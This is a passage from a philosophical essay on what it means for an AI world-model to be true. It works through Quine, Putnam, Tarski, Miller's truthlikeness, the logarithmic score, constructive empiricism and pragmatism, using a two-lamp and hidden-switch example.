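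This is a good defence of Quine's account as an account of the word "true". It also means the account gives little help to someone judging a network, who wants to know which of its claims to affirm. Quine himself insisted on distinguishing truth from warranted belief, and he looked to scientific method for warranted belief.

### Putnam's internal realism

Hilary Putnam, who had helped make the no-miracles argument famous, spent the late 1970s and the 1980s defending a closer connection between truth and evidence. *Truth as Sort of Epistemic* (Wright, 2000) traces how his position changed. Putnam opposed what he called metaphysical realism, according to which a theory could pass every test people might set and still be false. He argued, among other things, that one can systematically reassign what a theory's words refer to without changing any sentence's truth value.

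Putnam's alternative, internal realism, identified truth with idealised rational acceptability. On this view, a statement is true if it would be justified under ideal conditions for finding out. Like frictionless surfaces, these conditions are never attained, and people can't even be certain they have come close enough. A statement justified by present evidence may be false, since that evidence can mislead, but a statement that could not be justified under any conditions would not be true.

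Many readers took Putnam to mean that a single perfect state of inquiry would settle every question. Alvin Plantinga found a surprising flaw in that view. Call the claim that inquiry has reached this state Q. On the view in question, any claim is true exactly when investigators would believe it if Q held. Now apply this to Q itself:

1. Suppose Q could hold without the investigators believing it. Q would then be true without meeting the condition for truth, which the view rules out.
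2. So, necessarily, if Q held, they would believe Q.
3. But this is exactly what the view requires for Q to be true.
4. So Q is true, and inquiry has already reached its perfect state.

Nobody thinks that it has. In 1990 Putnam replied that he had never had a single state in mind. To judge "there is a chair in my study", a person should be in the study and look, with the lights on, good eyesight and a clear head. Other statements need other conditions. This seems to avoid Plantinga's argument, because conditions that are good for judging whether there is a chair need not be good for judging whether the conditions themselves are good. But Wright asks whether anyone can be certain that the two sets of conditions never coincide.

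By the early 1990s Putnam had given up the position. His example was Lizzie Borden, whom a Massachusetts jury acquitted in 1893 of murdering her parents with an axe. It may be true that she killed them even if nobody can ever establish it, and if it is true, it is true only because she did it. Putnam no longer saw anything mysterious in saying that some killers are never caught. Wright thinks a looser link between truth and evidence could survive this concession.

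Internal realism would set a stricter standard for a world-model than predictive accuracy so far. Even if the box behind the two lamps stayed sealed forever, it would matter what someone who opened it would be justified in believing, so Switch and Copy would still differ. The standard is less useful when nobody can describe conditions good enough for judging a claim, which may be common for claims about the inner quantities of a large network.

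### Judging a model by its own truths

A judge who tests a world-model using theory-internal truth could ask whether its claims are true by the model's own definition of truth or true according to the judge's own theory. People easily confuse these two tests. Quine's view doesn't support the first, because a judge who calls a claim "true" is speaking from within the judge's theory, not the model's.

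Judging a model by its own truths fails because almost any model passes. Take the theory that a goblin controls both lamps and has never made a mistake. It is true in the following structure:

- Domain: {lamp 1, lamp 2, goblin}
- "Goblin" applies to: {goblin}
- "Controls" applies to the pairs: {(goblin, lamp 1), (goblin, lamp 2)}
- "Has made a mistake" applies to: nothing

Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every consistent first-order theory is true in some structure. A theory is consistent if nobody can derive a contradiction from it, and first-order if it generalises only about objects, not about properties or sets of them. Leon Henkin later found a proof that builds the structure from the theory's own vocabulary. Whenever the theory implies that something of a certain kind exists, Henkin adds a name for it. He then adds further sentences, without creating a contradiction, until the theory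 contains either each sentence or its negation. He uses the names as the objects in the domain, counting two names as one object if the theory contains the sentence that they are equal. A predicate holds of the named objects exactly when the theory contains the sentence that it does. Every sentence of the theory is true in the resulting structure.

The test therefore excludes only inconsistent theories, such as one that puts a goblin in control of both lamps and also denies that anything controls lamp 2. It is much weaker than checking predictions, because a theory that predicts badly can still pass. For example, "The lamps are never in the same state" passes because it is true in a structure where lamp 1 is on and lamp 2 is off, although anyone in the room can see that the lamps always match.

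Networks produce probabilities rather than sentences, but they raise the same problem. Suppose a fourth model of the lamps, Independent, treats each lamp as a separate coin toss. It gives each of the four combinations probability 1/4, so by the score introduced earlier it loses two bits a minute. Switch loses only one bit a minute in the real room and is clearly better there. But suppose that the judge tests both models on data that Independent generates. The lamps now disagree half the time, and since Switch gave disagreement a probability of 0, its loss becomes infinite the first time this happens. Independent wins. The same holds in general. If data come from a distribution *q*, the expected loss of a model *p* is

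−Σ *q*(x) log₂ *p*(x),

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. Every model has the best expected score on data drawn from itself.

A theorem of Tarski's adds a further difficulty, which is that a rich enough theory can't define its own truths. Suppose that a consistent theory had a predicate True that obeyed Tarski's schema for every sentence S of its language:

True("S") if and only if S.

Any theory that includes elementary arithmetic can describe its own sentences by coding them as numbers, and this allows a logician to construct a sentence L for which the theory proves

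L if and only if not True("L").

Putting L for S in the schema gives "True("L") if and only if L". Since L is equivalent to the denial of True("L"), L holds if and only if it does not, so the theory is inconsistent. Quine constructs such a sentence in English by writing the words "yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation" after a quotation of those same words. Following the instruction in the resulting sentence produces that same sentence, so the sentence means that it is itself false.

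A sufficiently rich world-model therefore can't contain a complete definition of truth for its own claims, and anyone who wants one has to use a richer language. But Quine shows how to build a series of truth predicates, each covering sentences that the earlier ones leave out, and thinks the lowest is already good enough for most purposes, including classical mathematics. The theorem applies just as much to the judge's theory, though Switch and Copy are far too simple for it to apply to them. It does not imply that truth lies outside every theory.

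### Judging a model by the judge's theory

Judging a model by one's own theory is a real test, because the model can fail it. A meteorologist who finds a network puts high pressure in the middle of a hurricane can say the network is wrong. The test becomes harder to apply when the network's theory predicts everything the judge's theory predicts but uses different concepts.

Two theories can differ only in their wording. *Evolution of Quine’s Thinking on the Thesis of Underdetermination* (Adeel, 2015) describes an example in which someone swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook. The new book's claims about "electrons" contradict the old one's, but both books imply exactly the same observations. Most people would say that the new book contains the same theory in a perverse notation, and Quine agreed. By his 1975 criterion, two formulations express one theory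 if they are empirically equivalent and a reinterpretation of the predicates in one makes it logically equivalent to the other. Switch and Reversed-switch are therefore the same theory, because swapping "up" and "down" turns one into the other. Switch and Copy are different theories, because no such swap turns Copy's two objects into three.

Quine was more troubled by theories that no known reinterpretation reconciles. His example comes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. In one theory, space is infinite and objects keep their size as they move. In the other, space is a finite sphere and everything shrinks as it moves away from the centre. A traveller heading for the edge never reaches it because their steps shrink too, and they never notice the shrinking because their ruler shrinks with them. The two theories fit all the same observations, but the second needs the term "centre of space",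 and the first has nothing that corresponds to it.

Quine used an idea from the philosopher Donald Davidson to reconcile two theories that contradict each other. The disputed sentence must contain some theoretical term that observation doesn't determine, so one can spell the term differently in each theory and treat it as two terms. The theories then use different concepts and no longer conflict. The remaining question is what someone who holds one theory should say about the other.

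If the rival is clumsier, Quine would exclude its foreign terms from the language as meaningless because they add nothing to what people can predict. He compared them to "phlogiston" and "fate". If the rival is just as simple and natural, he saw two options. The sectarian still calls only their own theory true and treats the other's special terms as meaningless, on the grounds that there is "no higher access to truth than our evolving theory, however fallible". The ecumenist calls both true because it seems unfair for an empiricist to favour one of two theories with equal evidence.

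Quine went back and forth between these. Combining the two theories into one would make both true, but the extra terms would complicate the theory without improving its predictions. Davidson suggested keeping the theories apart and calling each of them true in a neutral language that includes the vocabulary of both. Quine worried about what else such a language would have to contain, and objected that it would bring in a third theory nobody had asked for. He also thought the sectarian lost very little, since a sectarian can admit that the rival theory is equally well supported and switch to it whenever that is useful. In the end he decided the choice was largely a question of words.

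Quine added that both theories describe the same world. He compared them to two ways of finding the diameter of a sphere that nobody can enter, one with calipers and one with a tape measure. Kemp finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no truth higher than the theory's, because it suggests a reality permanently out of reach. He prefers to doubt that such rivals are possible, and reports second-hand that Quine came to regret the passage.

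Adeel shows that Quine had doubts about the rivals too. In 1970 he held that any theory of the whole world must have rivals that no reinterpretation can reconcile with it. In 1975 he called this general claim untenable, partly because he misread a theorem in logic. He kept a more modest claim, that scientists may face two theories that look like rivals and never discover the possibly very complicated reinterpretation that would show them to be the same.

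### An AI with different concepts

Suppose an AI predicts exactly as well as human scientists do but uses concepts that nobody can translate. A sectarian judge would say that its claims in those concepts are neither true nor false, because they are not claims at all in the judge's language. This is an odd conclusion about a system at least as reliable as the judge, and an AI that reasoned the same way would be equally entitled to dismiss human physics.

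An ecumenist would call the AI's world-model true, but could only do so in a language that included the model's concepts. A judge who had learned that language would no longer be applying the theory they started with. The ecumenist would also call both models true because they predict equally well and are equally simple, so the judgment would depend mainly on an evidential standard.

Simplicity is a problem for both, since Quine uses it to decide between truth and meaninglessness. A concept that is natural for a network with thousands of internal numbers may be very clumsy for a person, and Quine doesn't discuss which standard should count.

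The easier and more likely case is an AI that makes many claims in words the judge already understands. Quine would accept new findings stated in such words as information from a dependable outside source. He compared this to the way mathematicians used an elaborate computer program to prove that four colours are enough for any map. But the judge should then be willing to let the AI's findings change the theory used to judge it. Otherwise an AI would fail the test for being right where human science is wrong.

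Quine's problem also concerns theories of the whole world that agree on all possible observations. Switch and Copy agree only while nobody touches the lamps, and they describe one room, so people can use what else they know about wiring to judge between them. In practice, rival world-models are likely to be more like Switch and Copy than Poincaré's two spaces, so a judge would have far more evidence than in Quine's example.

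### Closer to the truth, but in which words?

A judge might ask only which of two imperfect models is closer to the truth. In the 1970s the philosopher David Miller showed that the obvious method, counting each model's mistakes, can give different results depending on the choice of words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) works through his example.

Suppose that tomorrow will be hot, rainy and windy. Forecast A is for cold, rainy and windy weather, so it contains one mistake. Forecast B is for cold, dry and windy weather, so it contains two. Forecast C is for cold, dry and still weather, so it contains three.

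Some people might share our word "hot" but use "minnesotan" and "arizonan" as their other two basic weather words. Weather is minnesotan if it is either both hot and rainy or neither, and arizonan if it is either both hot and windy or neither. Tomorrow's weather is hot, minnesotan and arizonan. Forecast A is cold, rainy and windy, so it is neither minnesotan nor arizonan. The table translates all three forecasts.

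| | Ordinary words | Mistakes | New words | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | – | hot, minnesotan, arizonan | – |
| A | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| B | cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| C | cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The order is reversed, although each forecast describes the same weather in both languages. Speakers of the other language can define "rainy" using "minnesotan", as weather that is either both hot and minnesotan or neither, so we can't dismiss "minnesotan" as a complicated word defined in terms of simpler ones.

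A realist can reply that only some predicates match real divisions in nature. Rain is a real kind of weather and being minnesotan isn't, so only the first count matters. The philosopher David Armstrong held that mature science gives the best guess about which predicates are the real ones. A judge who doesn't yet know which predicates those are will find it hard to estimate how close a model is to the truth, although there might be evidence, for example about which properties enter into causes and effects.

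Other realists deny that the translations are accurate. A differs from the truth in one respect in the ordinary vocabulary but in every respect in the new one. If a possibility's identity depends on which other possibilities are next to it, the two columns can't be describing the same possibilities. On this view, two groups of forecasters could go through the same weather and draw corresponding conclusions, yet one group could end up close to the truth and the other far from it. According to the encyclopedia, a realist who wants to avoid this has to say that some sets of concepts really are better than others.

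Researchers can at least investigate which predicates are basic to a network. Suppose a network stores "hot" and "rainy" as two separate numbers, each 0 or 1. A linear probe can read off either number but can't read off "minnesotan", because no weighted sum of the two is always higher when they agree than when they differ. If the network stored "hot" and "minnesotan" instead, a linear probe could read off "minnesotan" but not "rainy". But this shows only which predicates are basic to the network, and a realist also wants to know whether they match real divisions in the weather.

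The score in bits doesn't have Miller's problem, as long as it's applied to the whole state of the weather. "Hot, rainy and windy" and "hot, minnesotan and arizonan" are the same outcome, so a forecast that gives it probability 1/8 loses three bits in either language. We therefore don't have to choose between the vocabularies to judge a model only by its predictions, though we do to measure how much of the hidden truth it has captured.

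### Comparing an AI with one's own picture of the world

*Clarifying alignment fundamentals*, a post on the AI forum LessWrong, describes the judge's position in similar terms. It distinguishes personal concepts, which a being defines using only what it perceives, from universal concepts, whose definitions can draw on all the information in the universe. A person's concept of an apple depends on light, taste and smell, so it can also apply to a good fake, but the universal concept applies only to real apples. The two concepts correspond to the extent that they apply in the same situations, which depends partly on the surroundings. For example, a person's concept of an apple is less accurate in a room full of wax fruit.

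One objection on the forum was that universal concepts serve no purpose, because nobody has access to them. Suppose people must evaluate an AI's forecast of human society 10,000 years from now. They can't check the forecast, so they compare the AI's methods with those they would use themselves. In practice they always compare the AI with their own model of reality, never with reality itself.

The premise seems right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Someone who measures a table reads only the marks on the tape measure, which may be in the wrong place. The measurement is still about the table, and it is wrong if the table is a different length. A realist can say the same about a judge's model. The model developed through contact with the world, and the judge uses it to find out about the world, so a comparison with it can be about the world and still be mistaken.

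According to the forum discussion, such a judgement can go wrong in two ways. The world in which people learned to forecast may be too unlike the distant future, and people may underrate a method that would have worked well. Describing these as errors assumes that there is something for the judge to get wrong. Quine could accept this too, since the theory he speaks from includes the claim that human methods are fallible.

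There is a practical danger behind the objection. Comparing an AI with the judge's model reveals only the mistakes they don't share, and an AI that learns from human writing is likely to share many of the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly believed that lamp 1 controls lamp 2, a network trained on the judge's notes might learn the same error, and the judge would mark its answer correct.

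## Prediction in place of truth

The lamps behave the same way whatever anyone has written in their notes. So a judge who worries that a network has copied the judge's own mistakes can stop comparing theories and score the network on how well it predicts what the lamps do next. People who make prediction or usefulness the standard disagree about how it relates to truth. Some identify truth with predictive success. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen keeps the ordinary notion of truth but thinks science only has to be right about what people can observe. Pragmatists, starting with C. S. Peirce and William James, tie truth to inquiry and practice, and some of their successors conclude that inquiry shouldn't aim at truth.

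### Scoring a prediction

Statisticians call the loss of −log₂ *p* bits per observation the logarithmic score. The probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given what came before. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so a judge can score a model minute by minute and add up the scores.

The score also rewards honesty. Suppose the chance of rain is 70%. A forecaster who reports 70% will lose 0.88 bits on average, one who reports 50% will lose 1 bit, and one who reports 90% will lose 1.10 bits. A simpler rule might set the penalty at one minus the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under that rule, the average penalty would be 0.42 for the honest report and only 0.30 for a report of 100%, so forecasters would gain by exaggerating.

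Finally, the score shows how strongly a record favours one model over another. If one model loses *n* bits fewer than another on a record, that record multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 2ⁿ. After 20 minutes in which the two lamps always match, Switch has lost 20 bits and Independent, which treats the lamps as separate coin tosses, has lost 40. The record therefore favours Switch over Independent by about a million to one. As before, it can't separate Switch from Copy or Reversed-switch.

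If the lamps' shared state is as random as a coin toss, no model can have an expected loss below one bit a minute, and the three models tie for the best possible score. But if the lamps follow a hidden schedule, a model that includes the schedule has zero loss, and one bit a minute is a poor result. The judge can use the scores to rank the models, but not to determine how much room for improvement is left.

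It also penalizes certainty heavily. The table adds a model called Cautious Copy, in which lamp 2 copies lamp 1 only 90% of the time and otherwise does the opposite.

| Model | Loss when the lamps match | Loss when they differ | 1,000 minutes, all matching | 1,000 minutes, one mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, Copy, Reversed-switch | 1 | infinite | 1,000 | infinite |
| Cautious Copy | 1.15 | 4.32 | 1,152 | 1,155 |
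| Independent | 2 | 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

One burnt-out bulb would move Switch from the top of the ranking to the bottom, even if the switch exists and works exactly as the model describes.

### Truth as predicted experience

In *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, Gordon Seidoh Worley argues that a belief is true to the extent that it predicts what people experience. Worley prefers this to a correspondence theory because correspondence requires assuming a world for beliefs to match, and every extra assumption is another chance to be wrong. Nobody can avoid trusting experience. Even people who suspect that they live in a simulation got the idea from evidence that reached them through their senses. Worley doesn't deny that there is an external world, but treats it as a hypothesis that people can infer from experience, like any other, and that plays no part in the meaning of "true".

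One commenter replied that an assumption does harm only if people refuse to revise it, and correspondence theorists can revise theirs. The commenter also thought that declining to explain why predictions succeed doesn't count as a simple explanation of their success. Correspondence theorists probably don't need the assumption anyway, because they can define a true belief as one that matches an independent world without assuming that such a world exists. If it didn't exist, beliefs about it would not be true.

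Another commenter tested the view on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. A large enough grid can contain a working computer, and so perhaps thinking inhabitants. Suppose one of them claims that there is a complete list of which cells are on at each step, and that the list obeys four rules. The claim is correct, though no inhabitant could write out the list. Worley at first answered that the inhabitant would be right only by coincidence. The commenter replied that the inhabitant could treat the claim as a hypothesis, see all its predictions come true, and end up almost certain of it. Worley accepted this and objected only to taking the claim for granted from the start. This is a large concession, because the hypothesis covers the whole grid, including cells that no inhabitant will ever detect.

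On Worley's view, Switch, Copy and Reversed-switch are equally true of the room with the lamps. Asked about incompatible claims that predict the same experiences, Worley said that this seems fine, because consistency is often useful but not always. Someone who treats models as tools may well agree, just as a traveller may carry two different maps of the same city. One could also avoid the contradiction by saying that the three models are the same claim about the lamps, and that the switch is only a device for making predictions. But then it is hard to see why someone who believed Copy would be surprised to open the box behind the lamps and find a switch.

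Others take the equal scores as a refutation because, as correspondence theorists argue, a room can't both contain a switch and not contain one. The burnt-out bulb supports their objection, since it ruins Switch's score without making the claim about the switch less accurate.

The score also applies to whole models, not to single claims. "There is a switch" assigns no probability to any lamp reading until someone adds how the switch works. A commenter defending Worley accepted that a sentence predicts nothing on its own, but said that it guides the expectations of a person who understands it. The commenter added that, by that standard, questions can be true, and so can a piece of music that changes how a listener gets on with a partner. Truth in this sense is very different from what a judge wants to know about a weather model.

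### Being right about what people can observe

Van Fraassen avoids these problems by not changing the meaning of "true". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, scientific realists think that science aims at a literally true account of the world, and that accepting a theory means believing it. Constructive empiricists think science aims at truth only about observable things. They can accept a theory while believing only that it is empirically adequate, that is, right about everything observable. Van Fraassen allows that science may have other aims, but insists that truth about unobservable things is not one of them (Mohler and Monton 2025, *Notes to Constructive Empiricism*).

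A constructive empiricist can still read theories literally. On that reading, Switch posits a switch, and at most one of Switch and Copy is true. Two incompatible theories can both be empirically adequate without contradiction, because a theory can be empirically adequate without being true.

The case for stopping there is that a judge can compare a model only with more observations. *Why I Reject the Correspondence Theory of Truth* gives the example of a portrait with a scar on the wrong side of the sitter's face. A viewer who says that the scar is "in reality" on the other side is comparing the drawing with what they see, which is itself a model built by the brain. A psychologist studying colour perception would check what people see against an instrument, which relies on theory just as the ship's barometer does. At each stage people treat one model as if it were reality and use it to check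 another. This is a problem for correspondence theorists who say that success is at least a good sign of a match with the world, because nobody can measure how reliable that sign is without some other way of detecting the match. Realists who rely on the no-miracles argument face the same difficulty when they try to estimate how often false models predict well.

The forum post goes further than van Fraassen and concludes that truth just is practical success. In its thought experiment, an army of graduate students splits into groups, lives by different models for 30 days and counts the survivors. On this view, the real world is whatever makes plans fail. A commenter objected that the argument applies to success too, because people find out who survived by looking, and if every observation compares one model with another, so does this one. Another commenter pointed out that nobody has direct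 access to other people's experiences either, yet it makes sense to say that other people have them. The argument therefore limits what a judge can check, which is all a constructive empiricist needs, but it doesn't show that "true" means "practically successful".

Van Fraassen counts as observable anything that people could see with the naked eye if they were in the right place, such as the moons of Jupiter. This includes things that nobody ever sees, such as rain over an empty ocean or an ordinary switch in a sealed box. If Copy is meant as a full list of what is in the room, and there is a switch in the box, then Copy is not empirically adequate, however well it predicts the lamps. The switch is a latent variable for a judge who may only watch the lamps, but van Fraassen's standard depends on what human beings could observe, not on what this judge can observe.

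Critics find it odd that human eyesight matters so much, and odder still when the observer could be an AI with other sensors. They also point out that believing a theory is empirically adequate already goes far beyond the evidence, because empirical adequacy covers every observable event, past and future. They ask why someone willing to believe that much should refuse to believe in electrons. Van Fraassen answers that taking one risk is no reason to take a bigger one, especially when no observation could ever confirm the extra belief.

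### Why want truth at all?

Pragmatists ask what difference it makes to call a belief true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) explains, Peirce answered that true beliefs are the ones that would survive inquiry however far people pushed it. He thought people's problems would be simpler if they said they wanted beliefs that no doubt could shake, rather than "the Truth". James described truth as "only the expedient in the way of our thinking", provided it was expedient in the long run. John Dewey eventually largely dropped the word and made "warranted assertibility" the goal of inquiry, and Richard Rorty thought inquiry was better seen as aiming at agreement.

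Worley has moved in the same direction. *The Origin of Uncertainty* says the central claim of Worley's book *Fundamental Uncertainty* is that truth is grounded in usefulness, and therefore in what people care about. *Review of Fundamental Uncertainty* objects that this is hard to show without first equating truth with usefulness. What people care about clearly affects which truths they look for, but that is a much weaker claim.

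Bertrand Russell raised the best-known objections to James. He argued that some false beliefs are useful and some true ones are useless. For example, a commuter who believes that the 8:05 train leaves at 8:00 may never miss it. Russell added that it is often harder to find out whether a belief is useful than whether it is true, so usefulness is a poor test of truth as well as a poor definition. *The Appeal of Absurd Theories of Truth* tests the definition against ordinary speech. If "true" meant "useful to believe", the question "Is it useful to believe what is true?" would mean "Is it useful to believe what is useful to believe?" Witnesses in court could also swear to say what is useful.

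The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta avoids these objections because his pragmatism doesn't define truth as usefulness. In a 2025 draft, Dasgupta holds that inquiry should not aim at truth at all, and asks why truth as such should matter. True beliefs help people cure diseases, build bridges and arrive on time, but this gives people reason to want those results and whatever beliefs produce them, rather than truth as such. If Switch is true but Copy would serve every purpose anyone will ever have just as well, a realist has to explain what someone gains by preferring Switch.

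One answer is that people are curious about what is in the box and want to know for no further purpose. A pragmatist can count curiosity as one more purpose, but then truth matters only to people who happen to be curious. Another answer is that nobody can list all their purposes in advance. A person who only watches the lamps today may want to turn them on tomorrow, and then it matters whether there is a switch. This is a good practical reason to prefer a true model, including in AI systems, which people often use in ways their developers didn't expect. But it still values truth as a means, so it mainly shows that a pragmatist has little to give up in practice, and doesn't really meet Dasgupta's challenge.

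Other pragmatists think that dropping truth would damage inquiry. The philosopher Huw Price argues that without a norm of truth, speakers could criticise each other only for insincerity or for lack of evidence. Two people who sincerely disagreed, each with good reasons, would have nothing to settle. Cheryl Misak also keeps a single, objective concept of truth. Against pragmatists who believe in several kinds of truth, Misak (2026) argues that only the ways people try to secure truth vary between subjects. On Misak's account, a true belief is one that would stand up to reasons and evidence however far inquiry could usefully go. Inquirers can aim at such beliefs, but a judge can't use this definition as a test, because nobody can ever say that inquiry has gone far enough.

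### Knowledge without truth

Philosophers have traditionally held that people can know only what is true. A 2026 proposal on the forum LessWrong would drop this condition and define knowledge as justified belief.

Its main example is a guide named Chris, who has led groups across the same frozen lake every February for twenty years. The temperature has been below zero for weeks, and other people have crossed safely. At 2:55 one afternoon, Chris says "I know the ice is safe to cross" and takes a group over without trouble. On the way back half an hour later, the ice cracks and someone falls in. The ice had a hidden flaw that nobody could reasonably have found. The example adds a second lake, where Chris has exactly the same evidence but the ice is sound. According to the proposal, it makes little sense to say that Chris knows in one case but not the other, because the difference could not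 affect anything Chris thought or did at 2:55. On this view, saying "I know" tells others they can rely on the claim, and Chris was entitled to say it.

This is a fair account of when people are entitled to say "I know", but it works less well for what they say after they find out they were wrong. Chris would probably tell the rescuers "I thought I knew it was safe", not "I knew it was safe, and it wasn't". Price's point about disagreement applies here too. Suppose that a surveyor on the far shore has just scanned the ice with radar and found the flaw. If knowledge is justified belief, Chris knows that the ice is safe while the surveyor knows that it isn't. The proposal treats another person's concern as a reason to investigate further, so the two would look again once they met. But they would be checking whether the ice is safe, which neither sincerity nor evidence had settled.

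Justification also depends on truth. If 1,000 guides on 1,000 lakes all have the same evidence as Chris, and ten of the lakes have hidden flaws, the evidence may be good enough to cross on. If 400 do, it plainly isn't. The two cases differ in how many of the guides' beliefs are true. The proposal more or less accepts this, since it defines calibration in terms of truth and uses truth to check people's methods later. It no longer requires truth for an individual claim to know, but it still uses truth to distinguish good evidence from bad.

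Even if knowledge requires truth, people can credit an AI with knowledge without first verifying that its claims match reality. The proposal suggests that they should wait for verification, which they can never be sure of having achieved. But a claim can be true without anyone verifying it, and a judge can say on good evidence that an AI knows something and take it back later. The judge also sometimes has information that the AI lacks. For instance, researchers who wrote a network's artificial source can distinguish two cases that the network cannot.

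### Which predictions, and whose?

Anyone who replaces truth with predictive success has to say which predictions count. They can't be only the predictions that someone has made and checked. A commenter on Worley's post gave the example of a clock stopped at ten o'clock. Someone who looks at it once, at ten, gets a perfect result. Similarly, a network that had memorised the whole record of the lamps would lose no bits on that record, but might be useless the next day.

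Including future predictions helps, but people will never check most of what a model implies. Defenders can include every prediction that someone could have checked, but then something must determine what an observer would have seen. The answer that seems natural, that an observer over the empty ocean would have seen rain because it was raining there, explains the prediction by a fact that holds whether or not anyone observes it. The photon beyond the cosmological horizon is a harder case, because no one on Earth could check it even in principle. Another commenter imagined one person who holds the letters "Hlo elt!" and another, too far away ever to meet the first, who holds "el,raiy". It seems to be a fact about the two strings that taking letters from each in turn would spell "Hello, reality!", though nobody will ever experience this.

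Worley would say that people only infer such facts, and that the inference happens within experience. That is true of how people come to believe them, but a critic can reply that the question was what makes the beliefs correct. Van Fraassen sides with the critic here, because he holds that a theory has to be right about unobserved rain too.

It also matters whose experience the predictions are about. One of Worley's commenters asked about people whose experience is a biased sample. For example, a recruiter might hire anyone good at either mathematics or writing. If 200 of 400 applicants are good at mathematics, and half of those 200 and half of the rest write well, the recruiter hires 300 people. Of the 200 hires who are good at mathematics, 100 write well, while all of the other 100 hires do. A recruiter who expects colleagues who are good at mathematics to be worse writers will therefore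 predict the office very well, even though the two skills are unrelated among the applicants. Worley accepted that truth becomes subjective on the predictive view. A defender can avoid that by counting the predictions the recruiter would make about people outside the office, but that again relies on predictions nobody has checked.

An AI trained on filtered data is in the recruiter's position. If the judge's tests come from the same filtered data, the AI will pass them. A judge who relies on the logarithmic score therefore has to consider where the test data came from as well as the result.

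Another difficulty is that "this model predicts well" is itself a claim. Suppose a developer reports that a weather model lost 60 bits on last month's storms when it actually lost 75, and alters every record so skilfully that nobody will ever find out. Anyone who believes the report will correctly predict what the records show and what other people say about them. If truth were predicted experience, the report would be true, but most judges would say that the developer had lied to them.

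Worley describes the predictive view as one where predictions rest on further predictions, and ultimately on starting assumptions that nobody can justify. This may be harmless for someone who acts on their expectations and never calls them true, but a judge choosing between two models by their reported scores needs the reports to be right about what the models predicted and what the weather did. Constructive empiricists can readily say so, since they use "true" in the ordinary way for claims about observable things such as storms and records. Pragmatists who don't want inquiry to aim at truth can say that they care about storm warnings and not about the truth of reports. They still have a reason to care whether at least this one claim is true, because the altered records could lead them to pick the model that gives worse warnings.

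## What ties a model's states to things in the world

A developer's report about last month's storms can be false only because the word "storms" stands for storms. A network's internal states need a similar link to the world before anyone can call them right or wrong. If a number inside a weather network has the value 0.8, something must settle what it stands for, such as the air pressure over a certain stretch of ocean. Anyone who judges a world-model by correspondence therefore needs an account of reference. Putnam (1977) wrote in *Realism and Reason* that a realist must at least hold that each term has a determinate link to some piece of the world or kind of piece. He argued that nothing could supply this link.

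### Shuffling what words stand for

Putnam's simplest argument needs only three objects and one predicate. Suppose a room contains two lit lamps and a switch. "A" names lamp 1, "B" names lamp 2, "C" names the switch, and "glows" applies to the two lamps. Now suppose we change what the words refer to, replacing lamp 1 with lamp 2, lamp 2 with the switch, and the switch with lamp 1. "A" now names lamp 2, "B" names the switch, "C" names lamp 1, and "glows" applies to lamp 2 and the switch.

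| Sentence | Ordinary assignment | Shuffled assignment |
|---|---|---|
| "A glows" | Lamp 1 is in {lamp 1, lamp 2}: true | Lamp 2 is in {lamp 2, switch}: true |
| "B glows" | Lamp 2 is in {lamp 1, lamp 2}: true | The switch is in {lamp 2, switch}: true |
| "C glows" | The switch is not in {lamp 1, lamp 2}: false | Lamp 1 is not in {lamp 2, switch}: false |
| "Something does not glow" | True, because of the switch | True, because of lamp 1 |

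No sentence changes its truth value. To see why, write π for the shuffle. A name that used to refer to the object *a* now refers to π(*a*), and a predicate that used to apply to the set *P* now applies to π(*P*), the set of objects that replace the members of *P*. Since π never sends two objects to the same place,

π(*a*) is in π(*P*) if and only if *a* is in *P*.

Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones with words like "not", "and" and "something".

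The fact that switches don't glow does not rule out the shuffled assignment. If we add the predicate "is a switch" to the language, the shuffle makes it apply to lamp 1, which "glows" does not apply to under the shuffle, so "No switch glows" is true under both assignments. Button explains in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments* that no sentence anyone could add to the language would distinguish the two assignments. The proof also needs so little mathematics that a realist can hardly reject it.

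Someone might hope to fix the reference of a word by considering what would be true in other possible situations. Putnam had an answer to this as well, which Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, set out. Suppose "cat" and "mat" refer to different things in different situations:

- If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees.
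- If a cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree, the words refer to cats and mats.
- Otherwise, both words refer to quarks.

"A cat is on a mat" is then true in exactly the situations where it is true in ordinary English, although in many of them it is about cherries. PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument* explains that Putnam thought realists had to accept that "cat" might really mean cherries, and that their view must be wrong because this is absurd.

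### A theory that can't be false

Putnam's stronger claim is that a theory that passes every possible test is bound to be true under some assignment. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take a theory that is consistent, simple and elegant, and that predicts every observation correctly. Suppose it also implies that there are infinitely many things, and that this is right.
2. Every consistent theory is true in some structure, and this one is true in structures of every infinite size. Choose a structure with exactly as many objects as the world has.
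3. Pair each object in the structure with one piece of the world.
4. Let each word apply to the pieces of the world whose partners it applies to in the structure.

Every sentence of the theory is now true of the world. The goblin theory is a small example. It says that a goblin controls both lamps and has never made a mistake, and it is true in a structure with three objects. Suppose the room contains only the two lamps and a wall clock. If we pair the goblin with the clock, "goblin" applies to the clock, "controls" applies to the pairs (clock, lamp 1) and (clock, lamp 2), and "has made a mistake" applies to nothing. The theory is then true of the room.

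Most people would say that "goblin" was never intended to mean a clock. Putnam asks what "intended" can mean here. In his argument, the new assignment makes the whole ideal theory true, including every sentence that people would verify by looking, so it agrees with every observation. He could see no other condition that an intended assignment would have to meet, so he concluded that it makes no sense to say that an ideal theory might be false.

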